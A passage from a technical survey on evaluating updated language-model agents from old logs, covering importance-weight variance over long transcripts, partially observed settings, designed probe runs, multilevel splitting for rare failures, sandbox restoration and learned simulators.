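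More recent work has added options but has not made the choice easier. In *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026) test a value function on one-step and two-step predictions at once, with a share α for the two-step part. If the mixed prediction error is at most ε in every state, the value error is at most ε/((1 − γ)(1 + αγ)). At γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε for α = 0 and about 50ε for α = 1. However, the two-step part requires a product of two action ratios instead of one, which raises the variance.

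In simulations and on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, intermediate values of α sometimes gave better estimates in difficult settings. The best α depends on the environment, the function class and the data. Biswas and colleagues studied a range of values instead of proposing a rule, because picking the best one from the logs alone is hard, as it is for many other off-policy estimators.

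## Agents whose state is the whole transcript

Methods for large state spaces rely on similar states having similar weights or values. A language-model agent chooses each token after reading everything in its context, so its state is the transcript so far. Once two transcripts diverge, they never reach the same state again, so the ratio of state probabilities is the same long product of action ratios that the state-based methods were meant to avoid.

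### A tree whose branches never meet

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, describe text generation as a tree-structured process. The state before token t is the prompt plus the t − 1 tokens already written, and the next token is the action. A transcript has only one possible past, so the sum over routes that gives a state's probability has a single term and

d_t^π(s)/d_t^μ(s) = u_1 · u_2 ⋯ u_(t−1)

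where u_t is again the ratio of the two agents' probabilities for the action at step t. Tool outputs also enter the transcript, but their probabilities cancel as before if both agents face the same environment. Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*, make the same point about any partially observed process whose history serves as the state.

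Only one route leads to each state, so pooling changes nothing. Even with unlimited logs and exact state ratios, an evaluator would end up with per-decision importance sampling again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly states that the lowest achievable variance for this kind of process can grow exponentially in H.

A run with 80 commands and 50,000 tokens has the same weight whether one counts the commands or the tokens as actions, because the probability of a command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

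### The lowest variance without bias

Jiang and Li calculated that lowest variance in their Theorem 2. They assume that the state is the full history of observations and actions and that the only reward comes at the end. A final observation after step H carries any randomness in the grading. For a single logged run, the variance of any unbiased estimator is then at least

Σ E_μ[W_(t−1)² · Var(V(s_t) | s_(t−1), a_(t−1))]

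with t running from 1 to H + 1 and W_0 = 1. W_(t−1) is the product of the ratios before step t, and V(s_t) is the new agent's chance of success once the environment has replied. The variance inside the sum measures how much that reply, such as a test result, changes the chance of success. The first term comes from the draw of the task.

The squared weight comes from how seldom the old agent visits the right places. Take one history h followed by one action a. In n logged runs the old agent gets there about n·P_μ(h, a) times, and each visit shows one reply from the environment. The new agent's value depends on that reply in proportion to P_π(h, a). The uncertainty about the reply therefore adds

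P_π(h, a)² · Var / (n · P_μ(h, a))

to the variance of the estimate, which is P_μ(h, a)·W²·Var/n. Summing over all histories and actions gives the bound. If states recurred, visits by different routes would add up in the denominator. In a tree, every history has only its own visits.

The doubly robust estimator reaches this bound when its predictions are perfect. In the 60/40 example, its variance at 200 steps is then 80 per run, and no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance if the state is the transcript. When states recur, counting has a variance of 0.26. An evaluator can get below the bound only by accepting some bias or assuming something about how different transcripts are related.

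### When the bound is zero

Every term in the bound depends on randomness in the environment, so all the terms are zero if the task is fixed, the agent's commands determine every reply, and the grading has no noise. The only randomness left is then in the agent's own choices, and the evaluator knows their probabilities. Coding tasks in a sandbox can come close to these conditions, since the same edit to the same files usually produces the same test results.

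But the variance reaches zero only if the estimator's predictions are perfect, and an evaluator who could predict the new agent's success exactly after every possible transcript would not need logs. In the earlier example, predictions that were 5 percentage points too high for edits and 5 points too low for test runs added 159 to the variance per run at 200 steps. They would add the same amount in a deterministic environment, so at a success rate of 60%, 10,000 logged runs would give about as precise an estimate as 15 fresh runs.

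Some evaluation methods can need exponentially many logged runs even when the environment is fully known. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) gives an example in which the environment is deterministic and an agent chooses left or right at each of H steps. Two candidate agents behave identically after any history that contains a right. After a history of only lefts, one goes left again and earns 1, while the other goes right and earns 0. If the agent that produced the logs chose at random, that history appears only about once in 2^H runs, or once in a billion when H is 30. Until the logs contain it, no method that uses a candidate's action probabilities only on logged histories can tell the two apart. Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and marginalized importance sampling are all methods of this kind. Running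 the candidate once in the known environment would give the answer.

### Fifty thousand small differences

If the new agent's token probabilities have a KL divergence of 0.001 from the old agent's at each token, the divergences add up to 50 nats (units based on natural logarithms) over a run of 50,000 generated tokens. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's criterion, importance sampling then needs on the order of e^50 logged runs, or about 5 × 10^21.

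A divergence of 0.001 per token is small. If the logarithm of each ratio is normally distributed, as Cai and colleagues assume in one of their theorems, it corresponds to a typical difference of about 4.5% between the two agents' probabilities for a token. The weight of a typical logged run is then e^(−50), or about 2 × 10^(−22), and the mean square of the weight is e^100. The transition around 5 × 10^21 runs spans a factor of about 22,000 in each direction, but this width makes no practical difference. For 10,000 logs to reach the centre of the transition, the divergence per token would have to be below 0.0002.

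Updates to an agent differ in how many tokens they affect. Changing the rule for when the scaffold retries a failed command might alter a few decisions per run, but training the model further or rewording its system prompt can shift the probability of nearly every token.

### How training methods handle the ratios

The same product of ratios arises when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. They usually update the model several times on each batch of runs, so by the later updates it differs from the model that produced the batch. Cai and colleagues tracked the ratios while training with GRPO, a widely used method. The ratios for single tokens stayed fairly stable throughout a response, but the ratio for the preceding text moved further from 1 as the response went on. They were comparing successive versions of a model within one training run, and two released versions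 of an agent would probably differ more.

GRPO weights each token by its own ratio and clips ratios that differ from 1 by more than a threshold on the order of 0.1. It would therefore treat a token whose probability changed by 4.5% as practically unchanged. The ratios of a hundred tokens at 1.1 each would multiply to nearly 14,000, but GRPO never multiplies them, so it leaves out how earlier tokens affect which texts the model is likely to be continuing.

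Another method, GSPO, takes the geometric mean of all n token ratios in a response, which is the nth root of their product. It clips this mean when it differs from 1 by more than an amount on the order of 0.0001. In a response of 50,000 tokens, a geometric mean of 1.0001 corresponds to a full weight of 148. Cai and colleagues' method uses the geometric mean of the ratios up to each token, with a clipping range that narrows as the text gets longer. Its average scores were up to 48% higher than GRPO's in mathematics and 12% higher in coding.

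Geometric means have little variance, but they would be nearly useless for evaluation. In the example with 50,000 tokens, almost every run would get a weight of 0.999, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002. If the old agent succeeds 52% of the time and the new one 60%, the weighted estimate for the new agent would still be 52%. This bias is tolerable in training because the weights only need to help find an improvement, and new runs arrive after a few updates.

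For agents that work in several turns, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, take the geometric mean of the token ratios within each turn. They also examined a training run on search tasks that used token-level weights and collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, at updates 243 and 247, the ratios varied widely on tokens that only marked the output format. After update 250, the model increasingly broke that format, and the share of valid tool calls fell sharply. Errors in the model's predictions of future reward also contributed to the collapse. An evaluator who multiplied the ratios would have to include those for the formatting tokens, which have little to do with how well an agent searches.

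In *Advantage Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do use the full product of the ratios. They observe that it usually shrinks as responses get longer, because most ratios in a sampled response are below 1, and they welcome this as an incentive for concise reasoning. In an evaluation, the same shrinkage would favour short runs, as in the hospital records.

### Treating different wordings as one action

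An agent can often choose between two differently worded commands that run the same tests. If the old agent used each wording half the time and the new one uses the first 90% of the time, this choice adds 0.37 nats to the divergence. A hundred such choices add 37 nats, even though the agents do the same things. Treating both wordings as one action removes this contribution. Merging actions can never increase the divergence, because discarding detail cannot make two agents easier to tell apart.

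The estimate stays unbiased only if the result of a run does not depend on the wording once the merged actions are known. This condition might fail if the wording stays in the context and influences later decisions.

The probability of a merged action is also hard to compute. If the agent writes a few hundred tokens of reasoning before each command and the evaluator wants to compare only the commands, the probability of a command is a sum over every text that could have preceded it. The evaluator can estimate this sum by sampling the model's next step many times from the same point in the transcript. With 1,000 samples, the estimate for a command with a probability of 0.2 has a relative standard error of 6%. Over 80 such commands, the errors compound to a factor of about 1.8 for each of the two agents.

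Sampling for one logged run requires the new agent to generate as much text as it would in 1,000 complete runs. This makes sense only if the environment, rather than the model, is dangerous or expensive to run. If the earlier reasoning stays in the context, estimating each command separately is not enough, because the evaluator also has to average over everything the agent might have written earlier in the run.

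### A snapshot as the state

The evaluator could instead define the state as something smaller than the transcript, such as the contents of the repository's files. Different runs can produce the same contents, which makes pooling possible again. But this state leaves out the information an agent has from its transcript.

Suppose an agent can read an error log before it tries to fix a bug. The fix works 90% of the time if the agent has read the log and 30% of the time if it has not. The old agent reads the log in 20% of its runs and the new one in 80%, and they otherwise behave the same way, so their true success rates are 42% and 78%. Whole-run weights are 4 for the old agent's runs that read the log and 0.25 for its other runs, and they give the right estimate for the new agent. But reading the log changes no files, so the repository looks the same in every run when the fix begins. Pooling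 by snapshot therefore averages the weights to 1 and estimates the new agent's success rate at 42%, however many recorded runs there are.

Adding a note that the agent has read the log would remove this bias. A summary of the transcript is in effect a collection of such notes, and the evaluator has to guess which ones matter. The problem is smaller if the scaffold itself replaces the old transcript with a summary, because the summary and the condition of the environment then contain everything that affects the rest of the run. But two long summaries will seldom be identical, so the evaluator would still have to decide which ones to treat as equivalent.

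Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured the bias in a small simulation with a hidden state that is always 0 or 1. The old agent acted on the hidden state, and the evaluator saw only a noisy observation of it. In 10,000 runs of 100 steps, treating the observation as the state gave an estimate of 7.0 when the true value was 4.94. When the old agent's preference was reversed, the estimate was 3.0 and the true value 5.03. The estimate was correct only when the old agent ignored the hidden state. An evaluator who replaces the transcript with a summary is in a similar position, because the old agent acted on details that the summary leaves out. Unlike the evaluator in the simulation, though, this one may still have the full transcript and can use it to compute the action ratios.

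Some training methods already group steps in this way. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's step with other steps taken in similar situations, judging similarity by the state of the environment rather than by exact text. It applies this method to simulated household tasks and to WebShop. If a group mixes situations that are really different, the training signal gets worse, but later runs can correct it. In an evaluation, the same mistake directly affects the estimate.

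### Weighting only the recent past

An evaluator can also keep only the most recent ratios, as Guo and colleagues do. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (Hu and Wager, 2021) works out when this is justified. A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) has a hidden state that follows the usual Markov rule, but the agent sees only observations. One example in the paper is a phone app that sends health prompts to a user whose mood affects the response but is never recorded.

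Their estimator multiplies each reward by the ratios from its own step and the k steps before it. They assume that the influence of the starting state shrinks by a factor of e every t_0 steps, a quantity known as the mixing time. The bias then falls as e^(−k/t_0). The variance grows as e^(ζk)/N, where N is the total number of logged steps and ζ is the logarithm of the largest action ratio. With the best choice of k, the mean squared error is of order

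N^(−2/(t_0·ζ + 2))

which is polynomial in the amount of data and does not get worse as runs get longer. Longer runs in fact help, since they add to N.

The amount of data needed to halve the standard error now grows exponentially with the mixing time, t_0. In the 60/40 example, where ζ is 0.18, it takes about 14 times as much data if t_0 is 10 steps and about 2,200 times as much if t_0 is 50, instead of the usual 4. Hu and Wager prove that no estimator can improve on this rate without further assumptions. In their worst case, an agent moves up a hidden ladder while it keeps giving a treatment and falls to the bottom when it stops. Only the top rung affects the outcome, and the old agent rarely reaches it.

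The result is about the long-run average reward of a new policy that looks only at the current observation. A coding agent reads its whole transcript, and its early design decisions can matter until the end. The method would be much better suited to an agent that handles a stream of short, nearly independent requests.

### Using the future to stand in for a hidden state

*Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2022) avoids the long product by scoring what happens after each step. For example, a server might be either healthy or broken, and the new agent's chance of success might be 0.9 if it is healthy and 0.3 if it is broken. The logs do not record the server's condition, but they do contain a later health check, which passes 80% of the time if the server is healthy and 30% if it is broken. If each run is scored 1.14 when the check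 passes and −0.06 when it fails, the average score is 0.9 for healthy servers and 0.3 for broken ones. Averaging the scores over all logged runs therefore gives the new agent's value without anyone knowing which servers were healthy.

In practice, the evaluator does not know the chances of 0.9 and 0.3 either and has to learn the scoring function g from the logs. For every history, the scores have to satisfy

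E_μ[u_t · (r_t + g(F_(t+1))) − g(F_t) | history] = 0

where F_t is the stretch of observations and actions that begins at step t, and discounting is left out. This is the backward step of fitted Q-evaluation, with the future in place of the state. The method needs futures that say something about the hidden state and histories varied enough to separate the hidden states from each other. Coverage has to hold only for the hidden states, not for whole histories.

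The scores become very large when the future is only weakly informative. If a health check passes 51% of the time on healthy servers and 49% on broken ones, the scores would have to be 15.6 and −14.4. Zhang and Jiang showed in 2024 that the bounds on these scores could grow exponentially with the length of the task, which would cancel the method's advantage. They also found coverage conditions on histories and futures under which the error stays polynomial.

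Both results apply to agents that act on the current observation or a short window of recent ones. Uehara and colleagues mention a window of four frames for an Atari agent and 16 for OpenAI Five, which plays a team video game. The guarantees weaken quickly as the window grows, and a language-model agent's window can include the whole run.

### Agents that remember everything

For new agents that act on their full history, Zhang and Jiang (2025) give a method that avoids the problem with the all-left history. The evaluator fits a model of the hidden process to the logs by maximum likelihood, then runs the new agent inside the fitted model. With fixed coverage constants, the error is of order H²/√n, so the number of logged runs needed grows as H⁴. The table shows when a polynomial number of runs is enough, assuming good coverage of actions and histories. An observation "reveals" the hidden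 state here if it helps predict that state, even imperfectly.

| Old agent | New agent | Each observation reveals the hidden state | Only a longer future reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | No memory | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| No memory | Acts on history | Polynomial with a fitted model | Polynomial with a fitted model |
| Acts on history | Acts on history | Polynomial with a fitted model | Exponential in the worst case |

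The evaluator also needs a list of candidate models that includes the true one, with the right hidden states. Including a model that produces exactly the right observations is not enough. In one of Zhang and Jiang's examples, such a model has more hidden states than the real process, and maximum likelihood again needs about 2^H runs to choose correctly.

Last month's coding agent and this month's both act on their history, and the output of one command seldom reveals everything relevant about a repository. They therefore belong in the last cell of the table, which Zhang and Jiang left open but conjectured was intractable. Jajoo proved the conjecture using the two corridors that look alike. A month later, *Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave a separate example in which the number of runs needed grows as 4^(H−1). With 20 steps and 50 billion logged runs, an evaluator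 still has at least a 3-in-8 chance, in one of two possible environments, of missing the true value by more than 1/8.

Both examples distinguish knowing the current state from knowing how the environment works. The old agent remembers its last reset, and that memory influences its later actions, so its behaviour reveals the current state. But each reset also erases the evidence about the earlier event that the new agent's value depends on. Repairing Jajoo's example by adding the old agent's memory to the state would require data from runs that have never reset, and only about one run in 22,000 reaches step 24 without a reset.

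Luo and colleagues also give a condition under which the number of runs needed again grows polynomially, as H². Every candidate model must have a scoring function, like the one for the server, whose average is right after each possible history, not only on average over histories, and the scores must have a bounded mean square. In a variant of their hard example, scores that are right on average over histories have a mean square below 2,660, while scores that are right after every history need a mean square that grows as 4^(H−2).

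Better logging can keep the number of runs needed from growing with task length. If Jajoo's logs recorded which corridor the agent was in at the second step, four runs would be enough at any length. Luo and colleagues studied a sensor that can read the hidden state once per run. If the evaluator knows how reliable the sensor is, it is best to read it early, before a reset destroys the evidence. If the sensor has an unknown bias, the number of runs needed still grows exponentially with H when all the readings are early. The evaluator also needs some readings taken after a reset, when the distribution of hidden states is known, to calibrate the sensor. If a fixed share of runs goes to each kind of reading, the number of runs needed no longer depends on H. For a coding agent, the equivalent of an early reading might be saving the state of a database before the agent rebuilds it.

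### Missing and extreme probabilities

Every method that uses action ratios requires both agents' probabilities for the logged tokens. If the old agent ran on a commercial model whose provider does not release these probabilities, the evaluator cannot compute the weights. Recomputing the probabilities later requires the exact old model, prompt and sampling settings. If the provider also hides the model's reasoning, the evaluator could use only the probabilities of the visible commands, which are the sums that take so much computation to estimate.

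Recomputed probabilities may also be slightly wrong. Li and colleagues say one source of unstable ratios is a mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. An error of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, would compound to a factor of e^50 over 50,000 tokens.

Developers often make agents less random by lowering the temperature, a setting that concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. This makes the logs much harder to reuse. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the old agent picks one of two tokens 60% of the time and the new agent picks the other 60% of the time. The divergence between them is 0.08 nats. At 0.1, each agent picks its more likely token 98% of the time and the divergence is 3.9 nats, almost 50 times as much. At zero, the old agent never picks the token that the new agent always picks, so collecting more logs doesn't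 help. A developer who expects to reuse the logs could keep the temperature higher while collecting them, but the logged agent would then differ slightly from the one customers use.

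## Adding new runs, restarts and simulators to old logs

If the old agent never opened the debugger, no weighting of its logs can show what happens when the new agent opens it, so the evaluator has to get that information elsewhere. A few well-chosen new runs may be enough, and restarting the agent partway through a task can make very rare failures common enough to count. A simulator trained on the logs avoids the real environment, but its mistakes don't show up in any standard error.

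### Choosing where the new runs go

Suppose the new agent spends half its steps in situations that make up only 1% of the old agent's steps. The evaluator has 1,000 logged runs and can collect 100 more. If the new agent is used for all 100, half of the steps in those runs will be in situations the logs already cover well.

Li and colleagues, who called such gaps audit blind spots, design a separate probe policy for the new runs. Let d^π(s, a) be the new agent's discounted share of steps in state s with action a, and let q(s, a) be the same share in the logs and probes combined. They choose the probes that minimise

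Ψ(q) = Σ d^π(s, a)²/q(s, a)

This is the mean square of the state weights d^π/q, which equals the chi-squared divergence, Σ (d^π − q)²/q, plus one. Its minimum is 1, when the combined data match the new agent's behaviour exactly, and it is infinite if the new agent does something the data can never contain. If the evaluator estimates both shares accurately enough, the mean squared error of the estimated value is at most a constant times Ψ/n.

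In the example, Ψ is 25.3 for the logs alone. Adding 100 runs of the new agent reduces it to 4.8, and adding 100 probe runs that spend 90% of their steps in the poorly covered situations reduces it to 3.0. However, Ψ does not measure risk, so the most informative probe may be dangerous in a live system.

A probe has to start where runs start and move as the environment allows, so it can't start directly in states where the data are thin. Its distribution x must therefore meet the same balance condition as the new agent's, with the probability of each state equal to the probability flowing into it. Every x that meets this condition belongs to some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. Since Ψ is convex in x and the constraints are linear, a standard solver can find the best probe policy.

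At the start, the evaluator knows neither the transition probabilities T nor the new agent's state distribution. Li and colleagues therefore split the probe budget into three rounds, each with four steps:

1. Estimate the transitions by counting them in all the data so far. For a state and action that never appear together, treat every next state as equally likely.
2. Move the new agent's state distribution forward through these estimated transitions.
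3. Solve for the probe policy that best complements the data.
4. Run it for a third of the budget and add the results to the data.

After the last round, they weight the rewards in all the runs by the ratio of state distributions.

### What the probes achieved

The table gives the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) on three tasks.

| Task | Logs only | Random probes added | New agent's runs added | Designed probes added |
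|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 100 logs, 5 probes | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Gridworld, 100 logs, 200 probes | 2.97 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 logs, 20 probes | 11.0 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 logs, 200 probes | 11.0 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Driving, 1,000 logs, 50 probes | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Driving, 1,000 logs, 200 probes | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

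Gridworld is a maze of 15 squares in which the old agent rarely gets past a wall. The new agent's true value is 3.02, so an error of 2.97 is about what an evaluator would get by always estimating zero. Five designed probes remove most of that error. With 200 probes, the error is about the same whether the evaluator designs them or just runs the new agent.

In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the true value is about 14. With 1,000 logs and 200 designed probes, the error is still 4.9. The comparison doesn't include the plain average of 200 runs of the new agent, which would have a smaller error if the standard deviation of returns were below 69. That seems likely, since a safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100.

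The driving test used Waymo's recordings of real traffic, replayed in a simulator for up to 80 steps. The old agent was the human driver, and the new one was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Using more than 50 designed probes did not reduce the error. With 500 logs and 100 probes, running the new agent gave a slightly lower error (0.016) than designed probes did (0.017). Per-decision and doubly robust estimates were numerically unstable in every setting.

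All of this assumes a Markov decision process with states that the evaluator can count or group. Li and colleagues sorted LunarLander's states into 160 groups and the driving states into 40. If the average reward within a group differs between policies by up to η, the error bound includes a term proportional to η² that adding runs can't remove. Their bound also assumes that the evaluator fixed the groups in advance, but the algorithm builds them from the same logs it uses for the estimate.

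For agents that act on their whole transcript, there is a simpler way to combine old and new runs. With 1,000 runs from the old agent and 100 from the new one, the evaluator can treat all 1,100 as draws from a mixture and give each run the weight

P_π(τ) / [(10/11)·P_μ(τ) + (1/11)·P_π(τ)]

This weight never exceeds 11, so the variance cannot grow exponentially. But on a long task, nearly all the old runs get a weight close to 0 and nearly all the new ones get a weight close to 11. The estimate is then almost the plain average of the 100 new runs, so the old logs add almost nothing.

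### Restarting from the runs that got furthest

Even with the new agent's own runs, estimating the probability of a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs takes about a million full runs for a relative error of 10%. Multilevel splitting, which dates from the 1950s, reduces that number by breaking the failure into stages. To delete a production database, an agent might have to find the password, connect to the server, get permission to write, and then delete the data. If the agent has a 0.1 probability of reaching each stage after reaching the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.0001.

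The evaluator starts N runs and saves the complete state of each one that finds the password. The next N runs start from these saved states, drawn at random with replacement, and the evaluator repeats this for every stage. The product of the shares of runs that succeed at each of the four stages estimates the probability of the failure.

If a run has a 0.1 probability of passing a stage, the share of N runs that pass has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N. The relative variances of the four stages add up to approximately 36/N. A relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, so the evaluator needs 3,600 partial runs per stage, or 14,400 in total. If each covers a quarter of the task, they take as many steps as 3,600 full runs.

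Splitting's advantage over direct counting grows with the number of stages. With m stages, each of probability 0.1, splitting needs about 900m² partial runs, while direct counting needs 100 × 10^m full ones. For ten stages, that is 90,000 partial runs against a trillion full ones. In the ideal case, then, the number of runs needed grows quadratically with the number of stages instead of exponentially.

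The stages have to be about equally hard. If their probabilities were 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.001, the same precision would take about 401,000 partial runs instead of 14,400. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) restates the known result that, for a fixed number of stages, the variance is smallest when their probabilities are equal. As the number of stages grows, the relative variance approaches −ln(p)/N, which for p = 0.0001 is 9.2/N. Evaluators rarely know the probabilities in advance, but they can set each threshold during the test so that a fixed share of runs passes it. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) finds that, with many runs, this method has the same variance as the best-placed fixed thresholds.

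The ideal calculation also assumes that every run enters a stage with the same chance of completing it. Suppose half the runs that find the password have a 19% chance of connecting to the server and the other half have a 1% chance. The average is still 10%, but the evaluator now has to estimate how common each kind is from a limited number of saved states. If every survivor is copied ten times, the formula in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) gives this stage a relative variance of about 16/N instead of 9/N.

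Splitting suits language-model agents in one respect, because it works even when states never recur. The agent's memory is its transcript, so the evaluator can copy it exactly and continue each copy with its full history.

An evaluator can also restart the new agent from a saved point in one of the old agent's runs. Then only the decisions before that point need weights. In the 60/40 example, restarting at step 20 of a 200-step task reduces the mean square of the weight from 2,551 to 2.2. The new agent still has to make the other 180 decisions itself, so restarting is worthwhile mainly when the early steps are slow or expensive.

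### Stages that miss the real route

The agent might also wipe the database through a faulty cleanup script, without ever finding the password. The four stages don't include that route, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting the omission.

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues introduced a milestone method for testing dangerous capabilities, in which the agent starts each stage of a task from a state that the evaluator has prepared by hand. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method depends on an untested "transport assumption", that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those from states the agent reaches by itself. The paper also shows that multiplying the stages' success rates can give a wrong estimate for the whole task when a shared cause affects several stages.

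For instance, on one day in ten, a server might have a faulty configuration that makes all four stages easy, while on other days none of them is possible. An evaluator who tests each stage on separately chosen days finds a 10% success rate for each and multiplies these to get 0.01% for the whole task, but the true probability is 10%. Restarting from states the agent reached avoids this error if the saved state includes the server's configuration, because the later stages would then succeed every time.

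Højmark et al. (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the milestone method reduces variance but underestimates the true success rate on many real-world tasks. When a capability is dangerous, underestimating it is worse than overestimating it.

### Restoring the environment

Copying the transcript is not enough if the agent has changed files, installed packages or left programs running. The evaluator must restore the files and the programs' memory together, or a program may keep working with the contents of a file that no longer exists.

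Restarts inside a sandbox have become fast. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint and restores a coding agent's sandbox in about 2 milliseconds on average. At that speed, the 10,800 restarts that the four-stage example needs after its first stage would take about 20 seconds. They would take over an hour with E2B, an existing sandbox that took 425 milliseconds per restore in the paper's tests.

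*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that remote services are harder to restore because they may provide neither snapshots nor an undo function. If an agent updates a remote database and writes a local report about it, restoring the sandbox removes the report but leaves the update. The paper's system therefore records a compensating action for each supported change, such as writing the original rows back. Some changes have no such action. An agent can't take back an email to a customer, for example, so the evaluator would need a test copy of the mail service.

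### Splitting in driving tests and language models

Driving simulators avoid this difficulty because they can usually restore any moment exactly. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applies splitting with thresholds chosen during the test. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) scores how close each simulated drive comes to breaking a traffic rule. It discards the drives that don't come close enough, replaces them with copies of the others, and reruns the copies from partway through. Driving also suits splitting because a car usually approaches a violation gradually.

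*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to single language model responses. The method pauses the model at checkpoints and sorts the unfinished responses into groups with similar prospects. It then copies responses in small groups and drops some from large ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any grouping, even one that overlooks a route to the failure.

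An unbiased estimate can still be useless. On one prompt, a small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation with a probability of about 0.0000124. This reference figure has a relative error of 28%, because it comes from roughly a million direct samples, of which only 13 were toxic. With random groups, the method was 0.18 times as efficient as direct sampling, and 91% of its estimates were zero. Grouping by the toxicity of the text so far raised this only to 0.38, since the opening of a story may contain no sign of what follows. Grouping by the model's internal activations early on and by toxicity later worked best, at 2.16 times the efficiency of direct sampling. In the ideal case with many stages, the gain at this probability would be about 7,000 times.

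They also tested requests for harmful content on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. In two of three categories, where the model complied 2.6% and 3.8% of the time, the weighted ensemble's estimates varied at least as much as estimates from direct sampling would. The weighted ensemble did help when they changed the definition of failure after sampling. On another story prompt, they lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3. Two importance-sampling methods then gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on the original failure. The weighted ensemble's existing samples gave estimates within 14% of the reference, and most were within about 2%.

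An agent's progress towards a failure may be easier to see than a story's, because finding a password, for example, is a definite event. But someone has to know that the event matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling but covers only single-turn queries. It notes that extending the method to conversations of several turns would require a model of how the user responds.

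### Simulators learned from the logs

A learned simulator, or world model, predicts the next observation from the history and the latest action. The new agent acts inside the simulator, and the evaluator averages the predicted returns. This method needs no importance weights and no new interaction with the real environment.

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues built a world model for language-model agents. It is a diffusion model, which produces data by starting with noise and removing it in steps. It generates a compressed version of the whole next observation at once, so a wrong word can't cause errors in the words after it. The agent reads this observation and picks an action, and the model then generates the next observation. Separate networks predict the rewards and the end of the run.

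They tested it on question answering, science experiments, household tasks and WebShop. The logs came from other agents, mostly general-purpose agents or earlier versions of the ones being tested. In each of five comparisons, they made five variants of one agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its actions with random ones, then checked whether the simulator ranked the variants correctly. A sixth comparison ranked ten variants of two agents. The table gives the rank correlation between the simulator's results and the real ones, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

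| Method | Average of six comparisons | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion world model | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct value model | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The failure of importance sampling is unsurprising because, with 50% random actions, the logarithms of the weights reached a magnitude of 35, a factor of about 10^15. Liu and colleagues attribute weighted importance sampling's good scores in some comparisons to ties caused by rounding.

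Even a correlation of 0.67 is weak evidence with only five variants, and its 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The ranking task was also easy in a sense, because we would expect an agent to get worse as more of its actions become random. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the values are accurate, so a simulator that overstated every success rate by 30 points could still have a rank correlation of 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the accuracy of the values and have no bound on the total error.

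The simulator may bias those values because it favours observations after which the new agent would be likely to take the logged actions. A correct simulator would not do this, since a web page doesn't depend on what the agent will click next. Exact importance weighting uses the ratio of the new agent's probability for each action to the old agent's. The ratios for later actions average 1, so they don't affect the next observation. Liu and colleagues treat the old agent's probabilities as unknown and leave them out. Favouring these observations does help with ranking, as the correlation on WebShop fell from 0.90 to 0.30 without it in a single-seed test.

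### How a small error per step grows

Imagine running the same agent in the real environment and in the simulator, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. Let ε be the largest probability, in any situation, that the two produce different next observations. By step t there have been t − 1 chances to diverge, so the probability that the runs have diverged is at most (t − 1)ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator scores them correctly, the expected reward at step t is off by at most that much. Adding up the steps gives

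ε·(0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2 ≈ εH²/2

The derivation also covers agents that choose actions based on their whole transcript. The bound is nearly exact when, for example, the simulated website wrongly crashes with probability ε at each step, ending a run that would have earned a reward of 1 at every step.

On a pass-or-fail task, only the final result counts, so the error in the simulated success rate is at most about εH. With ε = 0.001, that error can reach 8 percentage points after 80 steps and 39 points after 500. Running the simulator a million times reduces the standard error to at most 0.0005 and gives a 95% interval about 0.2 points wide, but the interval leaves out the simulator's bias, which may be as large as 39 points.

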